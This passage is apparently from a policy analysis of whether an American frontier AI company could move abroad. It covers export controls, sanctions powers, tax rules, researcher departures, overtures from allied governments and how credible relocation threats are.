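Woodruff replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies and make other countries rely on American technology, while a departing company takes those benefits with it. The government can also stop chip sales if AI becomes more important to national security, but it can't easily make a company return. This argument is persuasive about the government's motives, and the June order has since provided some evidence by showing that officials would disrupt a leading developer's business within hours. They withdrew the order after 18 days, but a freeze might need to last only a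 few weeks to scare off a company's investors.

Woodruff also expects a backlash if a company moves its staff and data centers abroad gradually. So far the government has mostly encouraged companies that build abroad gradually, as long as they remain American. For example, a developer that moved its headquarters to Toronto would lose the exemption for American companies sending AI chips to Malaysia. Trump's threat in November to tax foreign data centers suggests that this support may not last.

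### A headquarters in London and chips in Texas

A company might move its legal home abroad and keep renting American data centers. Export law has a gap because the November limits on remote access don't cover chips that an American company installs in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would help close the gap if it became law.

IEEPA fills the gap for now. Becoming a foreign company would make the developer easier to sanction, because its contract with Amazon would then involve a foreign national's property, and the president could prohibit the contract after declaring an emergency. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review.

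Moving abroad might not reduce an AI company's taxes. American tax law generally treats a new foreign parent company as American if the old shareholders keep at least 80 percent of it. If foreign investors bought a controlling stake instead, the president could block the purchase on national security grounds under the law on foreign acquisitions.

### Leaving one at a time

The government has much less power over people than over chips. Researchers can resign, move to Paris and join a rival. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, though employees who leave cannot legally take trade secrets with them.

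BIS has restricted Americans' work abroad before. In October 2022 it required them to get a license to support advanced chipmaking in China, and some gave up their jobs there. Applying such a rule to AI researchers in France would be a much larger step, because the 2018 act ties this power mainly to weapons and to foreign military, security and intelligence services.

Woodruff accepts that employees can leave and take their savings, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with American companies. That is probably right for the next year or two, since the new employer would still need a frontier cluster. Over a longer period, a steady loss of researchers could matter more. It would spread American methods to companies that Washington doesn't control, without any single event dramatic enough to justify declaring an emergency.

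### What an ally could offer

Some allied governments have tried to attract Anthropic. After the Pentagon dispute, British officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a second stock market listing there, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. A person familiar with the talks called the second listing aspirational and unlikely, according to a Financial Times report cited by PYMNTS. In June, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in the EU. Pröll did not explain how this would work and admitted people would doubt it could be done, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

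Anton Leicht's March 2026 essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* concludes that no ally could take over a whole frontier developer soon. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through one American project, while the EU's public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI chips in total. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, ideally before OpenAI. Moving would mean reassuring investors again and listing on a smaller stock market, after OpenAI had already listed. A company that thinks the next few years will decide who leads in AI also won't want to spend them relocating.

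An ally's laws would offer limited protection from American sanctions. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. Many large companies left Iran anyway, because they needed American banks and customers more than Iranian ones. An AI developer in Paris would need American banks and Nvidia's chips.

But allies could retaliate. The Netherlands, for example, could delay exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, which TSMC needs to make American AI chips. This would make Washington hesitate, but it would also hurt the Dutch economy and the developer the Netherlands was trying to protect. An ally might take that risk to defend its own access to AI, but it seems unlikely to do so for a company that had just arrived.

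Leicht recommends a slower approach, in which allies try to attract a sizable minority of American developers' computing power and business. They could offer government contracts, favorable copyright and tax rules, and money from pension and sovereign wealth funds, while keeping Washington informed. If a developer then cut off the host country's access to its newest model, the host could shut down the developer's data center there. The arrangement would give the host some bargaining power and the developer somewhere to expand if conditions at home got worse. The developer would still be subject to American law, which is probably why Washington might accept the arrangement.

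### The threat to relocate

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while state officials reviewed the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. It could have made either move, because a company can stop serving a foreign market or move its offices to another state without the federal government's permission.

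An AI company's threat to leave the United States is much weaker, because the president can block the move and would probably want to. Members of Congress considering a safety law can therefore mostly ignore it. An offer from abroad doesn't strengthen the company's position much either. Leicht argues that the administration knows Anthropic can't leave, so a public invitation would only force the company to refuse and prove its loyalty.

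Companies can more believably threaten to put their next data center in Finland instead of Ohio. Founders can also start new companies abroad, which an asset freeze would not prevent. Lawmakers should take these possibilities seriously if a rule would add a year to construction. A president who opposed a safety law passed by Congress might decline to stop a company from leaving because of it, though that president would have to explain why an American AI leader had moved to another country.

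A company that can't leave has to rely on courts and politics when the government treats it unfairly. In the Pentagon case, the judge suspended the main measures against Anthropic long before the final ruling, according to Michigan Public. In June, no court had intervened by the time the Commerce Department reversed its decision.
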